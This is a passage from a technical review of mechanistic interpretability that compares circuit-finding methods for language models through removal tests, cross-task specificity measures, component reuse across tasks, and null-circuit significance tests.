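Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) used the removal test in *Slaying the Hydra* to evaluate JuntaLearner, a new circuit-finding method. JuntaLearner learns which sets of heads do the most damage when patched together, so it can detect heads that a one-at-a-time search would miss because backup heads compensate for them.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction (continuing a repeated block of random words) and entity tracking (naming the object in a given box). Each method ranked the model's attention heads, and the top $\ell$ heads formed the circuit of size $\ell$. To remove a circuit, they replaced its heads' activations with those from an altered prompt, such as an addition problem with different numbers.

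Let $Y_0$ be the intact model's logit difference, $Y_\ell$ its value after removing the circuit, and $Y_{\text{all}}$ its value after patching every head. Their measure of necessity, which they call kill, is

$$\mathrm{Kill}(\ell) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y_0] - \mathbb{E}[Y_\ell]}{\mathbb{E}[Y_0] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{all}}]} .$$

If the average logit difference is 3.5 in the intact model, 0.5 with every head patched and 0.8 with only the circuit patched, then kill is 2.7/3, or 0.9. They then remove the same circuit while the model performs each comparison task $j$, using that task's own prompts and scale, and compute

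$$\mathrm{Net}(\ell) = \min\{1, \mathrm{Kill}(\ell)\} - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{T}} \max\{0, \mathrm{Kill}_j(\ell)\},$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of comparison tasks.

Suppose removing a circuit does damage of 0.9 to its own task and 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 to four others. The last task improved, so it counts as 0. The average damage to the other tasks is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.25, and net is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. Without the floor at zero, the improvement would have offset harm to the other tasks and raised net to 0.70. Damage to the circuit's own task is also limited, with a cap of 1, so a circuit whose removal pushes the model towards the wrong answer, for a kill of 1.4, gets no more credit than one with a kill of 1.

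Net doesn't show how damage is distributed across the other tasks. Damage of 1, 0, 0 and 0 to the four tasks would also give a net of 0.65, even though removing the circuit would completely disable one of them. A low net is also ambiguous, because a net of 0.1 could come from a weak but specific circuit, with a kill of 0.1 and no effect on other tasks, or from a strong but unspecific one, with a kill of 0.9 and average damage of 0.8 to other tasks. Net therefore needs to appear alongside kill.

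### A benchmark for task-blindness

A positive net on one task doesn't show that a method distinguishes between tasks, because some tasks are more fragile than others. Suppose a task-blind method returns the same heads for all five tasks, and removing them does damage of 0.9 to IOI and 0.3 to each of the other four. Its net for IOI is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. For each of the other tasks, the average damage elsewhere is (0.9 + 3 × 0.3)/4 = 0.45, so the net is 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, and the five nets add up to zero.

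Without the cap and the floor, a method that always returns the same circuit must average a net of exactly zero when every task serves as a comparison for every other. Each task's damage then counts once in the method's favour and, spread over the other targets, once against it. The cap can only reduce what counts in its favour, and the floor can only increase what counts against it, so with them its average net is zero or less, however high its average kill.

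### Similar removal scores, different specificity

Vaidyanathan and colleagues summarise each method by averaging over circuits of 1 to about 25 heads, with more weight on small circuits. With 25 sizes, the circuit containing only the top-ranked head gets 19% of the weight, and the five smallest circuits together get 57%. They average faithfulness the same way, but over a different set of sizes.

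The table below gives the results over all 15 combinations of model and task. "Signed" methods rank heads by how much they help, and the others rank them by the size of their effect in either direction. MAttr (Matryoshka Attribution) is another method that learns its ranking, in this case by patching everything outside the circuit. The last column gives the average damage to the comparison tasks, which is the difference between kill and net because both use the same weights.

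| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net | Lowest net | Damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.28 | – |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| EAP, signed | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Exact patching | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
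| EAP-IG, signed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.24 |
| EAP | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 | −0.11 | 0.08 |

The last column has no entry for the tuned version because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings separately for kill and net. The tuning also gives it an advantage over the older methods, because they tried between 24 and 76 configurations for each combination of model and task and reported the best, with no similar search for the older methods. With one configuration per model, JuntaLearner performs about as well as exact patching.

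The three methods in the middle of the table, signed EAP, unsigned exact patching and MAttr, have almost the same kill, between 0.55 and 0.56, but their net scores are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.36. MAttr's circuits are also more faithful than the other two methods' circuits. A researcher who tested only the target task would prefer MAttr or consider the three methods about equal, although removing MAttr's circuits does nearly twice as much damage to other tasks as removing signed EAP's.

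Signed EAP-IG on Qwen3-1.7B is the clearest case of a method passing a single-task test but failing to discriminate between tasks. It matched the strongest methods on kill for four of the five tasks, yet its net was negative for three. So on at least two tasks, removing its circuit damaged the target task as much as removing the strongest methods' circuits did, but damaged the other tasks even more on average.

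The same heads kept appearing near the top of its rankings. Its lists for different tasks had a mean Jaccard index of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for exact patching. If the lists contained 25 heads each, an index of 0.28 would mean that two lists shared about 11 heads, whereas two random lists from the model's 448 heads would share one or two. Evidently, the shared heads can cause most of the damage even when they are a minority of each list, if they are the important ones.

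Any sound method would return heads that Qwen really does use for several tasks. Such sharing is common, but it can't fully explain this result. Signed exact patching had a net of at least 0.12 on every task in every model, so more specific sets of heads existed. For most of Qwen's tasks, signed EAP-IG also did no more damage to the target than the best other method did.

JuntaLearner can hold later heads at their ordinary values during its search so that backups can't respond. In Qwen, this improved specificity, raising net, but lowered kill and faithfulness. In the other two models, it lowered all three.

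### Including the MLPs

These experiments ranked only attention heads. In a separate comparison on the MIB benchmark, Vaidyanathan and colleagues left the MLPs out of kill and net because patching GPT-2's first MLP alone disables every task. Any circuit containing that MLP would have a kill near 1 and a net near 0, so all methods would score about the same.

Li and Subramani did include MLPs. Their removal test fixes the task and changes the circuit. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task A, in percentage points, after ablating the circuit for task B. With $n$ tasks, the specificity gap for A is

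$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B .$$

Every term in the gap concerns the same task, so a fragile task can't inflate the gap as it can inflate net. A method that returns the same circuit for every task has a gap of exactly zero on each one.

Li and Subramani used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions (ARC). They averaged their results over these tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

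| Parts in the circuit | Method | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

For circuits of heads and whole MLPs, EAP-IG is barely distinguishable from a task-blind method on this test. RelP does better on average, but only because of the two Gemma models, where its gap is about 13 points under zero ablation. In the other three models, the gap is within about one point of zero. Yet most EAP-IG circuits are clearly necessary. On average, the accuracy loss from ablating one exceeds the loss from ablating random components of the same number and type by 56% of the model's original accuracy.

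The gap could also be small because ablation does too much damage. If removing either of two circuits reduces accuracy to zero, their measured effects are equal, even if removing one would hurt accuracy far more in a gentler test. Some results fit this explanation. In most models, the addition circuit is specific when built from the top 1% of each prompt's components, but mostly not when built from the top 5% or more. For neurons, raising the share from 10% to 30% cuts the EAP-IG gap from 29.4 to 18.1 points. As with cross-task faithfulness, larger circuits look less specific, so a result at one size is hard to interpret.

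Circuits made of individual neurons are much more specific, but not for every task. Ablating the IOI neuron circuit doesn't change accuracy on IOI, so that circuit can hardly matter more for IOI than circuits found for other tasks.

### Choosing the comparison tasks

Any measure of specificity depends on which other tasks it includes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, tested sets of GPT-2 small's components on 12 tasks. They restricted the residual stream to directions associated with each set and measured the change in the right answer's logit advantage. This resembles a test of cross-task faithfulness, since it measures what a set can support. Their method had labelled one set as universal and others as specific to one task or a family of related tasks. Here are three of the sets on six of the tasks:

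| Set | Components | IOI | Greater-than | Subject-verb agreement | Coloured objects | Gender bias | Gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 9 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.79 | 1.34 | 4.51 | 1.82 |
| IOI | 6 | 0.67 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.53 | −0.46 | −0.16 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 2 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 2.20 | 0.95 |

The IOI set is the better IOI circuit, even though it scores 0.67 on IOI and the universal set scores 0.86. The other columns show that the IOI set helps only with IOI, while the universal set helps with every task. All nine universal components are attention heads in the first three layers.

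*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives a similar example from a removal test. Four of the five heads selected for a copying task were in the model's first two layers. Ablating the selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability) on copying. The effect on arithmetic was 0.139 nats smaller, or about two-thirds as large. The paper treats this as suggestive evidence of specificity and doesn't rule out general disruption.

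The subject-verb set shows how the choice of comparison tasks can decide the result. It seems highly specific when the comparison tasks are IOI, greater-than and coloured objects, but it helps more with gender bias and gendered pronouns than with agreement. Logit differences on gender bias tend to be large, and dividing by the universal set's effect adjusts for this. The subject-verb set then reaches 30% of that effect on agreement, 49% on gender bias and 52% on gendered pronouns. All three tasks may involve carrying a feature of a noun, such as number or gender, to a later word. Without the two gender tasks, Zhang and colleagues would have had no sign that the set did anything beyond agreement.

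A circuit can easily pass a specificity test on a distant task. For example, an IOI circuit can score near zero on addition without containing anything specific to indirect objects, because heads that copy names do little for a task whose answers are numbers. Such a score rules out complete task-blindness, but the circuit might still handle names in general.

Very close tasks have the opposite problem. GPT-2 probably completes a price range in much the same way as a span of years, so a sound method should find a greater-than circuit that works on both. Close tasks also distort averages. Suppose a task's score falls by 50 points when its own circuit is ablated, by 50 when the circuit for a near-duplicate task is ablated, and by 10 when any one of four unrelated circuits is ablated. The average drop for the other circuits is (50 + 4 × 10)/5 = 18, so the specificity gap is 32 points. Without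 the near-duplicate it would be 40. Li and Subramani's two sets of science questions are near-duplicates, so the gaps for those two tasks are somewhat too low. The five tasks in *Slaying the Hydra* also vary in how closely they are related. Four of the 26 heads in the published IOI circuit are induction heads, so removing that circuit should harm induction more than addition.

The most informative comparison task has similar prompts and answers but needs a different computation. For IOI, this could be a passage that mentions "Mary Smith" early and ends with "Mary", so that the model should continue with "Smith". Both tasks involve a repeated name and have a name as the answer, but here the model copies what followed the repeated name, while in IOI it avoids the repeated name and gives the other one. A circuit that only promotes names or detects repetition should matter for both tasks, so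 a circuit that matters only for IOI has passed a much harder test than a comparison with addition could provide. Some overlap would still be legitimate, since both tasks may use induction heads.

The model must also be able to do the comparison task. GPT-2 small can barely track entities, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not use entity tracking as a comparison task for it. If the intact model scores hardly better than it does with every head patched, the denominator of kill is close to zero, and a trivial change can look like severe damage.

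### Ratios with a small denominator

A selectivity ratio expresses specificity as a share of the circuit's performance on its own task:

$$S = \frac{f_{\text{own}} - f_{\text{other}}}{f_{\text{own}}},$$

where $f_{\text{own}}$ is faithfulness on the circuit's own task and $f_{\text{other}}$ is faithfulness on another. It is 1 if the circuit contributes nothing to the other task and 0 if it does equally well on both. That is easy to read when the circuit is good. If $f_{\text{own}}$ is 0.90 and $f_{\text{other}}$ is 0.45, then $S$ is 0.5, and an error of 0.05 in $f_{\text{own}}$ moves it only to 0.47 or 0.53. If the two values are 0.10 and 0.05, $S$ is again 0.5, but the same error moves it to 0 or 0.67.

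The ratio is meaningless when its denominator is negative. A circuit with a faithfulness of −0.1 on its own task and 0.2 on another gets −0.3/−0.1, or 3, which looks like very high specificity even though the circuit works better on the other task. *CircuitKIT* avoids this by marking its own transfer ratio as invalid when faithfulness on the original task is zero or negative.

Weak circuits are common enough for this to matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports 59 faithfulness scores for EAP circuits on the kind of data they were found on. Seventeen were below 0.3, including four that were zero or negative. The GPT-2 circuit for two-person IOI prompts mentioned earlier has a faithfulness of only 0.07 on its own prompts, and its selectivity ratio would be 9.9 against three-person prompts and −3.1 against prompts from another domain. The paper advises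 against inferring mechanisms from differences between such scores, because these circuits don't explain even their own data. It also recommends checking the intact model's accuracy on each variant, since a fall in faithfulness may mean only that the new prompts are harder.

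## When different tasks share components

Li and Subramani found 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, that appeared in EAP-IG's circuits for all six of their tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Such sharing counts against the method in specificity tests, but Li and Subramani point out that this assumes circuits for different tasks should differ.

Two circuits can therefore overlap because the method is task-blind or because the model reuses parts. The overlap alone doesn't show which, but comparing more tasks can help. A task-blind method should give about the same overlap for every pair of tasks. If the model reuses parts, overlap should be high for tasks that need similar steps and low for the rest, as in Hanna and colleagues' cross-task matrix. This pattern rules out complete task-blindness, but the parts that two particular circuits share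 could still be general-purpose components, such as GPT-2's first MLP.

It also helps to know what the shared components do. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a shared head might change with the task. It might respond to different facts, or its output might affect later components differently. If neither changes, a researcher who knows the head's role in one task should be able to predict its effects in another.

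Tasks that do share components may also have less in common than they appear to. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), heads selected on symbolic problems also affected the model's answers to problems in ordinary language. Both versions called for a yes or no, so the paper cautions that the shared heads may only handle that answer, not weigh the evidence.

### From indirect objects to coloured objects

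Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task called Coloured Objects. After a solved example, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. They chose this task because, like IOI, it seemed to require selecting one item from several in the prompt. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads, because GPT-2 small does poorly on Coloured Objects.

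Both circuits were traced by path patching. In each, duplicate token and induction heads detect the repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ in the middle. In IOI, S-inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in coloured objects, three "content gatherer" heads signal to the mover heads which object the question is about.

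The circuits share 25 heads. Four more are only in the IOI circuit (three S-inhibition heads and a negative mover head) and three are only in the other circuit, so the Jaccard index is 25/32, or 0.78. Two random sets of heads of these sizes would have an index of about 0.04.

A method that ignores the task could also produce an overlap of 0.78, so the results for two further tasks matter. Merullo and colleagues expected the greater-than circuit to differ because it relies on MLPs, and only three of its 18 components were also in the IOI circuit. They expected the capital-city task to reuse mover heads to copy the city's name. Four of its seven mover heads were also in the IOI circuit, but these were the only shared components out of 16. Path patching therefore returns different circuits for different tasks, and the overlaps roughly match what the researchers expected from the steps in each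 task.

GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three listed colours, but it is right only 49.6% of the time. The S-inhibition heads are active on this task, but they spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike, and the negative mover head mostly attends to the first token. If these heads work as they do in indirect object identification (IOI), making them attend to the wrong colours should improve accuracy. Merullo and colleagues tested this prediction in their main experiment by forcing the heads to split their attention between the two wrong colours.

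| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The rise in accuracy is not the best evidence of reuse, because the researchers told the model which colours were wrong, and pointing a negative mover head at wrong answers should help on many tasks.

The mover heads' response is more informative because the intervention didn't alter them directly. As expected from their role in IOI, their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The heads that mattered most for the task before the intervention also tended to gain the most (rank correlation of 0.69).

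A successful prediction like this is stronger evidence of reuse than overlap is, because it is less likely to occur without reuse. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. If a fall is 90% likely when the heads keep their roles and 30% likely when they do not, observing a fall favours shared roles by three to one.

The experiment shows that once the S-inhibition heads are set correctly, the mover heads respond to them in the same way on both tasks. This does not establish that the unaltered model relies on the S-inhibition heads to name colours, and the path patching suggests that it does not.

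Two tasks can reuse components even when their most important heads overlap little. In GPT-2 XL, the ten most important heads for IOI and the ten for coloured objects do not overlap at all, but five of the IOI heads (four mover heads and one negative mover head) play the same role on coloured objects. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports something similar for six instruction-following tasks. Across the tasks, attention heads mainly routed information and neurons mainly stored it or acted on it, but restoring the neurons selected for one task usually helped that task most.

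### Circuits for editing strings

With natural language, researchers can only guess which tasks a model treats as related. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied tasks whose relations follow from their definitions. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing strings. Six of these edit a single string:

- copy: ABC becomes ABC
- echo: ABC becomes ABCC
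- repeat: ABC becomes ABCABC
- reverse: ABC becomes CBA
- swap: ABCD becomes DBCA
- shift: ABC becomes BCA

For each operation they learned which neuron activations to keep, mean-ablated the rest, and tested the resulting circuit on the other operations. Here are the results for six pairs, with accuracy as the share of strings that the circuit edits without any error:

| Circuits X and Y | Jaccard index | X's circuit on task Y | Y's circuit on task X |
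|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, copy | 0.27 | 90% | 0% |
| Echo, copy | 0.39 | 83% | 0% |
| Swap, copy | 0.37 | 65% | 16% |
| Reverse, copy | 0.34 | 0% | 10% |
| Reverse, swap | 0.42 | 1% | 27% |
| Reverse, shift | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |

Transfer often works in only one direction. Repeating a string involves copying it, so it makes sense that the repeat circuit can copy but the copy circuit can't repeat. Overlap predicts transfer poorly. Repeat and copy have the lowest overlap in the table but the best transfer. The reverse circuit contains 57% of the copy circuit, compared with 42% for the repeat circuit, yet the reverse circuit never copies a string correctly.

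Some of these failures may come from the ablation. When Mondorf and colleagues tested a circuit on another task, they kept the average activations from the circuit's own task. A circuit could therefore fail because these averages push it towards its original operation, even if it contains the parts the new task needs.

Tasks can also seem to share a mechanism because they share answers. Copy and swap produce the same output except at the two ends of the string. Over the whole output, the copy circuit has a faithfulness of 0.64 on swap, where 1 means its output probabilities match the full model's. At the two ends, where the right answers differ, its faithfulness is 0.01 because it still copies.

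Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. The repeat and reverse circuits score 6% and 0% on echo, but their union scores 78%. On reverse, the union scores 10% and the reverse circuit alone scores 96%, so the union does not simply combine the two circuits' abilities. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the first one's activations towards another operation the model can perform. They offer this explanation after seeing the result, so it has not passed the kind of test that the coloured-objects prediction did.

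### Variants of one task

Although different tasks can share circuit components, circuits for the same task can also differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this on IOI, addition, sequence completion and entity binding (recalling which object is in which box). The researchers wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the number of people, the wording or the type of name, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in up to three models.

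Let $f_{ij}$ be the faithfulness of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$. The shortfall from using the wrong circuit is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f_{jj} - f_{ij}.$$

Some shortfall could arise by chance, because each test set has only 200 prompts. To estimate how much, the researchers drew two random samples with replacement from a variant's test set, measured the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile as the variant's noise floor. A transfer counts as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, but floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9.

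| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Even so, only three of the 21 IOI pairs transfer in both directions.

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms, but only three of them are clear both ways. Two of these replace the people's names in IOI with single letters, one in GPT-2 small and one in Llama-3.1-8B. The third compares questions about the first and last of eight boxes. In three of the other four pairs, one of the two shortfalls exceeds the noise floor by two points or less. In the fourth, the variant's own circuit has a faithfulness of 1.08 and the transferred circuit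 0.96, so the transferred circuit counts as a failure even though it is closer to the full model's behaviour.

The noise floor also doesn't include how much the circuit itself would change if EAP-IG ran on a new sample. It only shows how much a fixed circuit's score depends on the test prompts. Circuits found from two halves of the same variant's data had a Jaccard index of only 0.58, although this is far above the 0.026 expected of random edge sets. For the seven failing pairs, the index was between 0.30 and 0.48.

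A further experiment shows that a circuit can have high faithfulness on two tasks without any shared mechanism, because it can contain a separate mechanism for each. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on addition. The researchers then ran EAP-IG on an equal mixture of both tasks. The resulting circuit was no larger, but it reached 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both. The result depends on the method, because with plain EAP the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

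### Different edges that do the same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Five Pythia models had to continue a random sequence of words that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The researchers extracted 75 circuits using ACDC, which removes an edge whenever patching it barely changes the output. For each model, they extracted three circuits from each of four word-frequency bands and three from a mixed set of words.

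In the largest model, the edges of two circuits for the same frequency band had a mean Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two circuits for different bands. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from repeating the extraction on new prompts, and changing the band added little.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges unique to one band specifically helped on that band. They started with the edges found in all five conditions, added one band's unique edges, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band itself and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. Across the five models, this share ranged from 81% to 97%. All the circuits clearly outperformed random ones of the same size, so they were not arbitrary sets of edges.

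Whole circuits did not always transfer as well. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rarer-word circuits being larger. Edges also transferred broadly on a second task, subject-verb agreement. There, the rarer-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

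To check that the test did not always find transfer, the researchers also built a case where they expected none. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Before looking for circuits, they confirmed in six models that ablating the later attention heads broke only copying and ablating the later MLPs broke only recall. In these models, edges specific to either copying or recall gave no benefit on the other (mean transfer was −6%).

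The evaluation method affects how general a circuit looks. In the word-copying experiment, the shared core got between 12% and 62% of prompts right, depending on the model, when the researchers kept only its selected edges. When they kept every outgoing edge of the same components, it got between 51% and 99% right. Comparing whole components can therefore make a circuit seem to have abilities that depend on edges outside it.

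### One head with different inputs

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, examine what passes through the connections between components. Their method, ACC++, traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. When a head attends to a token, ACC++ searches for the earlier components, and the directions in their outputs, that caused the attention. It removes these contributions from the calculation, starting with the most influential, until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold.

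In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. "Mary and John went to the store, John gave" belongs to one group, and "John and Mary went to the store, John gave" to the other. In Pythia-160M, the circuits fell into more groups, according to the wording of the sentence, so on this measure neither model has a single IOI circuit.

The two groups in GPT-2 small share many components, including name mover 9.9, but this head receives different signals in each group. When the indirect object comes second, several earlier heads mark it with a feature that an automated procedure describes as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether their description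 fits, but the difference in the signals does not depend on the descriptions.

Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model. The model reused components across the four languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. So two circuits can contain the same heads even when those heads pass different information to each other. By contrast, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that 73% of the heads it associates with a task were shared between two styles of prompting, and that these heads produced the same outputs in both.

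Different signals alone do not show that one circuit would fail on the other's prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this for the two name orders in GPT-2 small, although with EAP-IG circuits. The circuit for prompts with the indirect object second scored 0.55 on the other order, close to the 0.59 scored by that order's own circuit. In the opposite direction, the transferred circuit scored 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the order's own circuit. The two circuits are therefore partly interchangeable, and calling them either one mechanism or two would hide this.

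### Deciding which tasks are unrelated

A test of discrimination needs tasks that the model performs using different mechanisms, but these results show that such tasks are hard to identify. The circuits for IOI and coloured objects share most of their heads, even though the tasks look unrelated. IOI with names and IOI with letters look like the same task, yet their circuits transfer poorly. Whether two circuits count as related also depends on whether one compares their components, edges, signals or performance.

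This lets a researcher explain any result. Similar circuits for two tasks can be attributed to the model reusing parts, and different circuits to the method's ability to discriminate between tasks. The result is not evidence for the method, because no outcome could have counted against it.

The researcher therefore has to say which tasks are related before running the method. One way is to compare the steps each task requires, as Merullo and colleagues did for coloured objects, greater-than and capital cities. This comparison may be wrong, because a model may not perform a task in the steps a person would use. Measuring relatedness is safer, as long as the measurement does not come from the method being tested. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked with direct ablations that their two rules used different parts of the model before they extracted any circuits.

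An unexpected overlap between circuits may still be a discovery about the model. But a researcher who explains it by saying that the model reuses components is proposing a new hypothesis, and needs to test it with a new prediction, such as what a shared head will do on the second task when the researcher changes what it attends to.

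## Null circuits: comparing with random and matched sets of components

Comparing a circuit with null circuits requires only one task, whereas a specificity test also requires a second task whose relationship to the first is known. A null circuit is a set of components chosen without knowledge of the task, such as 26 heads drawn at random from GPT-2 small's 144. If many null circuits perform indirect object identification (IOI) as well as the circuit that a method returned, that circuit's score is no evidence that the method found anything.

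Each way of choosing null circuits tests a different hypothesis about where the score comes from. Random sets of the same size test whether any 26 heads would do about as well. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer test whether only depth matters. A circuit that beats one kind of null may still score well because of something that null doesn't control for.

### From null circuits to a p-value

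The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide how to draw null circuits and what counts as a better score.
2. Draw $K$ of them.
3. Score the circuit and all the null circuits on the same prompts with the same ablation.
4. Count the null circuits that score at least as well as the circuit, and call this number $r$.

The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{r+1}{K+1}.$$

If the circuit were a draw from the null, it would be equally likely to take any of the $K+1$ places in the ranking, ignoring ties. The chance of finding at most $r$ null circuits at or above it would be $(r+1)/(K+1)$. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the circuit itself. Without it, $r = 0$ would give a p-value of zero, which a finite number of draws can't justify.

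With 100 null circuits, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The p-value can reach 0.05 only with at least 19 null circuits, and with five it can't go below about 0.17.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a six-head circuit with 200 random six-head sets from the same model, a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments. The circuit reached an AUC (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.953, and 8 of the random sets did at least as well, so $p = 9/201$, or 0.045. This is significant at the usual threshold, but the model has 16 heads and therefore only 8,008 possible six-head sets. If the sample is representative, about 320 of them match or beat the circuit, so it is far from unique.

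The test can be too easy to pass for two reasons. First, a search may select a circuit partly because it happens to do well on the search prompts. Null circuits don't have this advantage, so the comparison should use new prompts. Second, researchers sometimes draw null circuits only from components outside the circuit. The formula assumes that the circuit itself could have been drawn, so null circuits should be allowed to include its components.

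### Tests on six published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applies formal tests to six circuits. Two belong to networks made with Tracr, which compiles programs into weights, so the right circuit is known. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes the share of characters that are "x". The other four come from trained models: IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, Python documentation in a four-layer model, and induction in a two-layer model.

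Three of the tests take a perfect circuit as the null hypothesis, so a circuit passes unless the data contradict it:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the model is to outscore the circuit. Shi and colleagues allow a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.
- **Independence:** after removal of the circuit, the rest of the model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's scores.
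- **Minimality:** every edge should matter more than an edge added at random. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They repeat this at least 1,000 times, then check whether removing each of the circuit's own edges has a larger effect than 90% of these random removals.

In the other tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is no better than a random one. Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each reached a chosen size. They checked whether the real circuit was more faithful than these, and whether removing it did more harm than removing them. The last two columns below give the removal results, with random circuits of the same size drawn either from outside the real circuit or from the whole model.

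| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Worse to remove than random edges outside it | Worse to remove than random edges from the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass | – | – |
| Tracr, share of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass | – | – |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | Yes | Yes |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Yes | Yes |
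| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Yes | No |

The paper contradicts itself on whether the Python documentation circuit passes the minimality test. The main text lists it as a pass, but an appendix lists it as a fail and reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges stand out from the random ones.

None of the four circuits from trained models is equivalent to its model. The IOI circuit comes closest, outscoring GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, while the other three outscore their models on 3 to 10%. The IOI and greater-than circuits also contain unnecessary edges, since removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, or about half of the greater-than circuit's, hardly changed faithfulness.

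Passing the idealised tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because even a poor circuit passes when there is too little data to reject the null hypothesis. The induction circuit passed the independence test on only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the null hypothesis. In the comparisons with random circuits, too little data instead makes a good circuit fail.

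These comparisons also use a stricter null hypothesis than the formula above. Shi and colleagues test whether the circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits, while the formula tests whether it could be one of them. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 in their test. The formula happens to require the same number, since $r = 4$ gives 5/101, or 0.0495. But a circuit that beats all 100 gets a p-value of $0.9^{100}$, or 0.00003, from their test and 0.01 from the formula, so the two p-values are not comparable.

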